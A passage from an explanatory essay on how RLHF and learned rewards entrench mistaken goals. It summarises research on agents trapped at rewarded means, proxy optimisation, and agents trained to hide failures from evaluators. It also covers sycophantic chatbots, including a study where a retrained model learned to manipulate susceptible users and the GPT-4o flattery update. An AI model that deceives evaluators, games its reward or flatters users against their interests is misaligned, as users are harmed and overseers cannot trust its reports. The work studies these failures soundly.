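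### Scoring a means as an end

Ana's weights were far off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a very small error can be just as harmful if it confuses two kinds of goal. People want *terminal goals* for their own sake and *instrumental goals* as a means to something else. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but is thinking of her health. In the first case, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

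The main example is a world with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1 because it is unpleasant, and the end gives a large reward, M. At each step, an agent (the program being trained) can try to move on or stay put. Trying to move on from the common state works only with a small probability, ε. From the means the agent always reaches the end, and from the end it returns to the common state.

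If M = 100 and ε = 1/50, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It collects 99 points in 52 steps, or 1.90 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the reward model's only error is giving the means a score of 5. Moving on then earns (5 + 100)/52, or 2.02 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the score will stay there, and its true average will be −1, the worst this world allows. Even a score of 2 for the means would keep it there, although the end is worth 100. Such a small error is enough because the agent can collect the 100 only once every 52 steps, which averages less than 2 per step.

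A reward model can give the means credit because people look ahead when they choose. They like being one step from what they want, even if that step is unpleasant. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. In this example, the value of the means is 95 points above that of the common state, and the value of the end is 98 points above it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by value, and a developer fits a reward as if they were choosing by immediate reward, the fitted reward equals the value plus a constant. Comparisons of longer sequences produce a mixture of value and true reward. With the numbers above, a mixture of about 3% value and 97% true reward is enough to trap the agent. They also prove that, however small the share of value, the agent ends up with the worst average reward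 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The agent falls into the trap only if it can't reach the end often and can linger at a means that is worse than average in itself. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In an earlier study by other researchers, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A cured patient leaves, but the AI can repeat the one-minute exercise forever, so if the exercise is rewarded, the AI gets more reward by never curing anyone. They admit that a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, though the AI might then get stuck on some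 other means.

The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. Still, the conditions fit the lawyer's situation, because she can make partner only once but can always bill another evening. If her assistant's reward gives even modest credit for each evening at the office, filling her evenings with work may earn more reward than anything the partnership was supposed to lead to.

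This can happen even if she isn't wrong about anything. Long hours may really be the way to a partnership, in which case the error is in how the developer interpreted her choices. If she also wrongly believes that a partnership will make her happy, the fitted reward will record that belief as something she wants.

### Do people choose by looking ahead?

When developers learn a reward from clips of behaviour, they usually assume that people prefer the clip that contains the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and gave an example where it fails. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the second car has lost any points, but most people would surely prefer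 the second clip.

They propose that people respond to *regret*, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. If chance plays no part, then

regret = V*(start) − (reward within the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state if one acts as well as possible from then on. (It has nothing to do with Ana's V.) The car heading for the wall has high regret because its final state is worth so little.

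Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost money, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. They then gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short clips. Among pairs whose total rewards differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The regret model also predicted the preferences better than the usual assumption did. The study shows that people take the future into account, but it doesn't test whether they know what they want from it, because they were told what every outcome was worth in dollars.

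In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that misreading such preferences as plain reward often does surprisingly little harm. If people choose by regret, the developer learns the *optimal advantage* function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent that treats this function as its reward will still choose the best action in every state.

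The three-state world shows why this result doesn't contradict the one by Marklund and colleagues. With a reward based on value, the agent earns reward for being somewhere promising, so it can keep collecting it by staying there. A reward based on advantage is highest for the best move. Under that reward, moving on from the means scores 0 and staying scores −2.90, so the agent moves on. Which result applies depends on how people make their comparisons. The van experiment supports regret over immediate reward, but it doesn't settle what raters do in every setting.

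The reassurance also depends on learning the advantage accurately. If the learned function has errors, its values around some loop of actions may add up to a positive total, and an agent that treats the function as reward will repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will rush to finish, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing treating the learned function as reward with using it correctly. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the usual assumption is safe.

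Their analysis also suggests why RLHF works as well as it does for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply were the whole task. Under that simplification, the same code works whether the learned function is a reward or an advantage, so mistaking one for the other makes no difference. The simplification also gives a chatbot few chances to prolong an intermediate step in order to collect more reward later. An agent trained on the total score of months of work would have many more such chances.

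None of this corrects Ana's mistake. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good move. If she wrongly believes that another evening of work is her best move, the learned advantage will reflect that belief, and even a perfectly trained assistant will act on it.

### Leaving something out

The lawyer's statement has a different flaw from Ana's. Ana at least mentioned her friends, but the lawyer named only career success. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses targets that leave out part of what a person cares about.

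In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's true utility rises with each of them. Limited resources rule out having the most of everything, and each attribute has a floor. An AI maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. They first prove that if this process settles down, it leaves every omitted attribute at its floor. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted attribute a little, spend the resources on something in the proxy, and score higher. If Ana had never mentioned her friends, the assistant would put all 40 hours into work, and V would be 1.90.

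One example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. If no score can fall below zero, the best ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A ranking that maximises only revenue and engagement scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the site had started with 4 on each, this ranking would have lowered its total from 16.

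Their main theorem describes when the loss has no limit. It assumes that utility and the resource constraint are continuous, that both rise with every attribute, and that the set of states that satisfy the constraint and reach any given level of utility is *compact*. Compactness means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or falls below that level of utility. Under these assumptions, for any level of utility, however low, and any proxy that omits an attribute, full optimisation will push true utility to that level or below it if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

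The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that pursuing a proxy tends to go wrong but thinks compactness explains this poorly. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they might not be. For example, Ana can't spend fewer than zero hours with her friends, so as long as she uses all 40 hours, V can't drop below 1.90. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any utility with a lower limit, and a person's life could surely go badly wrong even if there is a limit to how bad a life can be.

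Neth suggests two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than when she started.

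If Ana never mentions her friends and starts with an equal split, she meets both conditions. Her best week includes 33.8 hours with friends, and no week without friends gives her a V above 1.90, compared with 4.47 now. Actual Balance is also fairly easy to check for a real person, by asking whether losing her friends altogether would leave her worse off than today, however well her career went. For the lawyer, it quite possibly would.

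These theorems don't apply to the Ana who gave friends a weight of 0.1, because the model covers only proxies that omit a feature. Neth distinguishes these from proxies that include every feature but give them the wrong weights. Even a weight of 0.1 leaves Ana half an hour with her friends, which raises V from 1.90 to 2.38. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm would begin.

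### When a flawed target still helps

People often benefit from using proxies. Someone who starts counting her steps will probably get healthier for a while. For Ana, the benefit depends on where she starts and where the assistant stops. She ends up better off if she starts at two hours of work and the assistant stops anywhere short of 12.2 hours of work, but no stopping point leaves her better off if she starts from an equal split.

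A poor target can also help someone who is wasting most of her resources. Neth gives an abstract case in which pursuing one of two good things raises total utility from 4 to about 4.25, because the starting point left resources unused. If Ana spent two hours on work, two with friends and the other 36 on nothing she cared about, V would be 1.41. Even an assistant whose goal covered only work would raise it to 1.90.

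Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the effect of optimisation strength. Their baseline is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about the world or what anyone wants. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. They prove that under certain conditions a highly capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will do far worse than this baseline, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about other outcomes, except possibly those in the same cluster. This assumption doesn't fit Ana's timetable, since a 20-hour week and a 21-hour week are nearly the same to her. The result is more worrying for an agent with a vast range of unfamiliar options.

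The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, which its authors call *Goldilocks' Law*. They let an agent maximise

λ × (proxy reward) − KL(agent's behaviour ‖ baseline behaviour)

where λ is the optimisation pressure and KL is the same measure of drift that appears in RLHF. For any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is some proxy and some positive λ that together beat the baseline. The only requirement is that some of the options which look equally good to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in how good they really are. This is a reason to keep the drift penalty and to stop training early. But the theorem promises only that some suitable proxy exists, and Ana's may not be one. If her baseline is an equal split, every positive amount of pressure toward her stated preference moves her the wrong way.

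Even extreme optimisation of a flawed target works in one special case. A commenter on the Tyre–Wentworth dialogue described a proxy equal to true value plus an independent error. If very large values are more common than very large errors, selecting ever harder for the proxy brings unlimited value. Another commenter replied that errors in misspecified goals usually aren't independent of the value. Ana's error, S − V, is an example. It equals 0.6(√w − √f), so the hours that raise it also take her away from her friends.

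Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing the target along the way can work when a fixed target would eventually fail. At each review, the person gives the AI a new proxy containing the attributes where a small shift in resources would currently matter most and least to her, and the AI keeps everything else constant. With a few extra assumptions about the shape of utility and the constraint, repeated reviews lead to the best possible state. Even if the AI doesn't hold everything else constant, the person can get steady improvement for a while by naming what matters most at each review, provided that the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she holds reviews.

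Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people usually use a proxy because they can't. Ana's problem is more basic. At an equal split, an extra hour with friends is worth more than twice as much to her as an extra hour of work. If the assistant asked, she would say that work was worth nine times as much, and she would give the assistant the same target again.

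A less demanding remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. The person only has to know whether her life is improving, not what matters or by how much. Neth admits that even this can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed and other events may cause a change. Ana could easily blame the early decline on a bad week, since V falls by only 0.08 as her work rises from 6.2 hours to 12.2.

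## Why does repeated feedback fail to correct the mistake?

Engineers usually get a design right by trying it, finding the faults and fixing them. The assistant might correct a mistaken goal the same way if the lawyer complained that its plan made her miserable and it changed the plan in response, but after seven years she still gives it five stars.

### One round of feedback

Suppose the assistant asks her at the end of every month how well it is doing and adjusts its behavior based on her answer. In March she bills 230 hours, a senior partner praises her work, and the assistant declines a friend's birthday dinner for her. She feels low for much of the month but still gives the assistant five stars.

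She rates the month by how far it advanced her career, so her rating is almost no evidence of whether she has the right goal. She would have given that March five stars either way. Ana would likewise prefer 39.5 hours of work to an equal split, however often the assistant asked.

The lawyer's low mood is better evidence, but much of the harm comes too late to show up in it, and paid raters never see that harm. One missed birthday does her little harm, and the friend keeps inviting her for another year or two. By the time the invitations stop, the assistant has received dozens of good ratings for the decisions that ended them.

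She could also blame a low month on the difficult client she had in March, the rain, poor sleep, or being 41.

She also has nothing to compare March with. She hasn't had a month of free evenings since she was 34, and an assistant that always follows the plan she rates highest will never give her one. *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a 2026 paper on why people put off healthier habits, describes a similar problem. People who expect a change to be more unpleasant than it would be may never start, even if they value the result and could manage it. If they never start, they can't find out that they were wrong.

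### Six bad months

Bayes' rule shows how much a run of bad months should change the lawyer's mind. Suppose she is 90% sure that her stated goal is right, which means odds of 9 to 1. A bad month has a probability of 0.5 if the goal is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. After six in a row, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, and her confidence should have fallen to 54%.

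But suppose the assistant explains each bad month as a temporary hardship she has to accept to get ahead. It says that the trial was exhausting, or that the first year in a new team is always hard. She comes to think that bad months are common even on the right path, and puts their probability there at 0.65. Each bad month now multiplies the odds by only 0.93, and after six she is still 85% confident.

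| Bad months in a row | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | 54% | 85% |
| 12 | 14% | 79% |

Real life would also include good months, which would push her confidence back up. If the goal is wrong, about 59 of the 84 months between her 34th and 41st birthdays would be bad and 25 would be good. Her confidence would end up at 84% with the explanations and below 1% without them.

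Her explanations may be true, and the trial may well have been exhausting. But an exhausting trial makes a month bad whether or not she has chosen the right goal, so it should raise the probability of a bad month in both cases. If such troubles occur at random and spoil 30% of the months that would otherwise have been good, that probability becomes 0.65 if she is right and 0.79 if she is wrong, and six bad months should leave her 74% confident. She stays at 85% because she raises the probability only for the case in which she is right.

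She also has good reason to discount some of the evidence, because the calculation treats the months as independent and one long trial could have spoiled all six. If it did, they count for little more than a single bad month, and she should still be about 87% confident.

An assistant can do more damage by choosing which facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a user who states a guess and then receives examples that the AI has picked to fit it. The user takes them for ordinary examples from the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that such users, on average, get no closer to the truth, while each becomes more and more certain of her initial guess.

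Facts can mislead in the same way. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations in which an undecided user voices an opinion in each round. The chatbot has two relevant facts and reports the one that best supports that opinion. Over 100 rounds, some of these perfectly rational users became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened more often when the chatbot could invent facts, but limiting it to true ones didn't prevent it, and neither did warning users that it might be flattering them. After a mixed month, the lawyer's assistant could similarly mention her bonus and leave out the wedding she missed.

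### Forgetting the prediction

To learn from a disappointment, the lawyer also has to remember what she expected. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to what they later felt. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, the researchers asked students to predict how happy they would be five days after a defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game predicted 3.95 on average. After the defeat they reported 4.89 and recalled having predicted 4.47, so the error they remembered was about half the actual one.

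Misremembering a prediction seems to get in the way of learning from it. In another of the studies, 40 students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be with and without it. Two months later, those who had bought it were no happier than those who hadn't. Students who remembered their predictions fairly well then lowered their general estimate of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Students who remembered them less accurately lowered it by 0.27 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

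People can also misremember an experience as matching their forecast. Meyvis and colleagues cite a study of cyclists who enjoyed a holiday less than they had expected but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had predicted. In both cases the forecast and the experience seem to match, so the person sees no error to correct.

In the last of the five studies, students who saw their original forecasts again before making new ones learned more from their mistake. The samples were small and the forecasts in that study were about jellybeans, but the remedy is easy to try. An assistant could save what the lawyer said at 34 about how she would feel as a partner, and show it to her at 41.

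### Training that hides problems

The mistake can survive because the lawyer learns too little, but the assistant may also learn the wrong thing from her. Wentworth, who defended Yudkowsky's claim about biased raters, makes this argument in an essay about AI that could kill everyone. He imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they can also earn the bonus by writing programs that fail silently. The dashboard then shows fewer errors even though customers have a worse experience. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the bonus rewards whatever lowers the count.

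Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. It rewards what looks good to a person, so it removes the problems people notice and favours behaviour whose problems they overlook. He calls it the only alignment method he knows of that makes problems less visible.

After a bad month, the lawyer's assistant can improve its rating by removing the cause or by persuading her that the month was worth it. If a difficult client was the cause, the assistant can help her hand the client to a colleague. But if her goal was the cause, removing it means turning down work she says she wants, which would lower the assistant's rating. Training on her ratings would then favour persuading her instead.

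Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol passed its early tests because the damage took decades to appear. Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, on a voter who can't find out by trial and error whether electing a particular candidate would help to create the society he wants. Wentworth says that people in most fields know what they want and are trying to get it, whereas in alignment, working out what they want is a central part of the problem.

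Commenters on Wentworth's essay objected that he had set up a false choice between a world where trial and error works and one where it fails. One wrote that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that the balance could fall anywhere between the two extremes. Wentworth replied that he thinks almost no cases fall in the middle, because companies will fix the faults their customers notice without help from alignment researchers, and RLHF can't fix the faults nobody notices. The commenter answered that there are cases in between, where finding a particular failure early leads researchers to a better method. Another reader pointed out that people can often restate a problem to make it easier to test.

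Nobody in this exchange measured how much RLHF fixes and how much it hides. For ordinary assistants, the commenters' continuous scale seems more realistic, since users complain about many things. But their complaints may improve everything except the assistant's goal. The lawyer's assistant could learn to book quieter hotels, protect her sleep before a hearing and keep the worst clients away from her. Each change would make her month better, but would also make it easier for her to continue a life that doesn't suit her.

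### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The executive in Wentworth's story sees a dashboard instead of the software. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of situation. In its model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only part of the sequence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. She judges the sequence by its expected value under that belief, G_obs(s). If a developer applies ordinary RLHF to her comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant.

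For any way of behaving, let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the result, counting zero when she doesn't, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

average G_obs − average G = E⁺ − E⁻

An agent trained on appearances, which is best by G_obs, has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than an agent that is best by G. This assumes that neither agent is also best by the other's measure and that what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened. The left side of the equation is then larger for the agent trained on appearances, so the right side must be larger too. This means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

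Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gains approval by making its results look better than they are. They call the fall in E⁻ *overjustification*, because the agent gives up real value to show off what it has done. A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves her supervisor well informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

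In one example, an agent installs software and can choose to suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −7 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values the log at −1.4. Hiding a failure makes the result 2 points worse but makes it look 3.6 points better to her, so RLHF trains the agent to hide failures. The incentive disappears only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 71%.

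Developers can try to correct for what the evaluator doesn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from the evaluator's choices which kind of success she would prefer. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), gives a guarantee that depends on whether the developer's model covers the evaluator's actual beliefs. Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet that condition when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

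All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what she wants and lacks only facts about what happened. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes collecting feedback after simulating the consequences, points out that Lang and colleagues leave out the interaction's later effects on the user's behaviour and well-being. The lawyer is wrong about what she wants, and she also learns about many of the assistant's decisions only from its own summaries. Lang and colleagues mention the problem of relying on an AI's own reports but leave it out of their analysis. Their example is an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures her that the money is growing.

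### Why developers' tests miss the mistake

Developers also look for faults themselves. They usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from its training, and check how often it predicts the person's choice. A high score shows that the model has learned to predict choices of that kind, but not that an agent trained on the reward will behave well.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how wide the gap can be. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

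| Task | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every example showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that the spoon should move further in that direction, when it should have learned that the spoon should be close to the mouth. Both rules reward the same movements until the spoon reaches the face. The trained robot kept moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the reward model scored its behaviour at 277, compared with 124 for the robot that had learned to feed people properly.

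A computer generated these comparisons from the true reward, so no human error was involved. Tien and colleagues recommend using more varied examples and asking for new comparisons as training goes on. That should help with the spoon, since anyone who saw it behind the patient's head would object. It wouldn't help Ana, because she would approve a plan with 39.5 hours of work.

A reward model that has copied Ana's mistake predicts that she will pick the 30-hour plan over the 10-hour one, and is right 86% of the time. A model that had somehow learned her considered judgement would predict the 10-hour plan and be right 14% of the time, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would reject the model that had learned what she would want on reflection.

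Audits look for faults that an accuracy score can miss. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to suggest features that a reward model might wrongly favour. Other models then rewrote answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers answers that have it and a separate judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers that don't.

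The method found strange faults in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a prominent ranking of reward models. The model often scored answers to political questions higher when they had three spaces between words. When users asked about events that had never happened, it scored answers with invented details 2.5 points higher on average, but the judge preferred those answers in only 16% of comparisons.

Developers can and should fix faults like these. But the audit compares a reward model with a judge that reads the same text, and neither has information about how the user's life turned out. A judge might well detect that a plan leaves Ana no time for friends, but it will object only if it puts its own standard of a good life above her clear statement that work matters more. If it follows her statement instead, the audit will show no bias, because the reward model has represented her stated preference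 correctly.

### When feedback does work

Feedback works much better for small everyday choices. If the assistant recommends a restaurant, the lawyer knows by the end of the meal whether she liked it. She can easily tell that the food was the reason, a bad dinner does no lasting harm, and she can go somewhere else next week. After a dozen dinners the assistant should know her tastes well, even if she described them badly at the start.

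People also predict their everyday feelings fairly well. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people each evening for a week how they expected to feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, people's predictions of their positive feelings were two points higher than their ratings of the day that evening, and three points higher than their ratings during the day. On days when someone expected to feel better than usual, they generally did.

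Participants' forecasts for a whole week were less accurate than their daily ones, at least for negative feelings. On average, they predicted a rating of 39.7, reported 23.7 during the week, and recalled 31.6 afterward. The study didn't test whether practice had made people good at daily forecasts, but people can check those every evening.

For larger choices, trying an alternative may be the most useful step. Suppose the lawyer, still 90% sure of her goal, takes three months of free evenings, and each month has a 0.4 probability of being good if her career should come first and 0.8 if it shouldn't. Three good months would lower her confidence to 53%, about as much as six bad months of her usual life would. Each month is stronger evidence because the two beliefs lead to such different predictions about a life she hasn't tried. A short trial can still mislead her, since she might enjoy the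 three months only as a holiday.

An experiment by Batista and Griffiths suggests that it matters how someone chooses the alternatives. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people's guesses were too narrow, such as "increases by two". A chatbot then gave them two more sequences, one at a time. When it picked sequences that fitted their guess, 8.4% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100. A similar share, 5.9%, found it with an ordinary chatbot that had no special instructions. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points.

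When people saw sequences picked to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half as many as with random sequences. An assistant that just argues with the lawyer might therefore teach her less than one that shows her a range of lives she hasn't considered. But this extrapolates a long way from a five-minute number puzzle, and people hold their ambitions much more firmly than a guess about even numbers.

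The method also needs enough attempts. One of Wentworth's commenters argued that, for AI in general, trial and error may eventually reach a solution but doesn't help if an irreversible disaster comes first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repeated reviews of the target have the same limit, because the person must revise the target faster than the AI changes her world. The lawyer can try fifty restaurants in a year, but she can probably try living in only two or three cities before she is 41. By the time she changes her mind, she will have lost some of the friends she neglected.

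## Do language models strengthen people's mistaken beliefs about what they want?

An assistant that explains away six bad months keeps the lawyer from finding out that she was wrong. By agreeing with her, it might also make her more certain than she was at 34. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Researchers first studied it mainly with factual claims, such as whether a model goes along with a user who thinks Nice is the capital of France. When someone says her career matters more to her than anything else, the assistant can't look up whether she is right.

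The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people comparing answers prefer those that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to satisfy it. Personalisation then gives the model information about what each user would like it to agree with. Experiments support parts of this account and show that affirming replies can make people surer of themselves within minutes. Most of the evidence that such replies entrench false beliefs about one's own wants over months or years is indirect.

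### Do raters reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy at several stages of a model's development. They began with three public datasets of human comparisons between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture differences in values. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

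| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Training can magnify even a weak preference like this. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a reward about 0.35 points higher for the more agreeable answer. In theory, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.35/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. If the answers differed in no other way and the model initially gave the more agreeable one half the time, it would end up giving it 67% of the time with β = 0.5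 and 97% with β = 0.1.

Real answers differ in many ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the comparisons without training a model on them. They also found that people often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was true. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Only Community Alignment had enough unsupported claims by users about themselves to analyse. On those, people favoured the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points, so at least some raters don't want a model to endorse whatever someone believes about themselves.

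The rubrics that developers give to automated judges can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had Anthropic's Claude write rubrics for them. The rubric for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rubrics stressed these values and in 36.9% when they stressed the opposite. The gap is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. But many people would happily endorse the user-centricity rubric, and an assistant that questioned the lawyer's priorities would lose marks under it.

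### What a user profile adds

Personalisation had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which invented users invited agreement, sometimes with a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

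The effect weakened when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. After about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), agreement was still 2.4 to 3.5 points above the rate with no personalisation. Earlier personal conversation also raised agreement by about two points without any profile, even when the conversation came from a different user. A long exchange about mathematics and science lowered it slightly. Personal conversation itself seems to make models more agreeable, apart from the information it provides about the user.

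Models also agreed inappropriately more often with people who sounded closed to disagreement. When given no profile, they did so for 34% of messages from these users, compared with 14% from users who invited other views. If the lawyer says she has made up her mind, she will probably hear fewer objections than if she asks what she might be missing.

These figures come from synthetic users, and a language model did the grading, matching human judgements on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked. The more serious problem is that the figures are hard to apply to the lawyer, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, and they think a model should respect a genuine preference. The lawyer's preference is sincere, so her assistant could pass a test of sycophancy, as it could pass an audit of its reward model, and still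 confirm her mistake each day.

### Training on the user's own approval

Companies can also train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from the people who receive the advice rather than from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users played by other language models.

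In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training and became more extreme in later ones. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by letting only a small share of users reward this. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

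Another setting resembles the lawyer's case more closely. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then tended to rate the chatbot's later messages more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led more people to go ahead and so raised its ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since few harmful choices bring pleasure so promptly and reliably.

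Their susceptible users were also easy to spot, because the researchers had asked for background details that implied gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. Real people give fainter signs, although an assistant that can read someone's email and old conversations has more of them to use. We can't infer from the experiment how many users a commercial model would target, but a developer could easily miss the problem, because the retrained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

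Six months later, OpenAI had a real failure of this general kind. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

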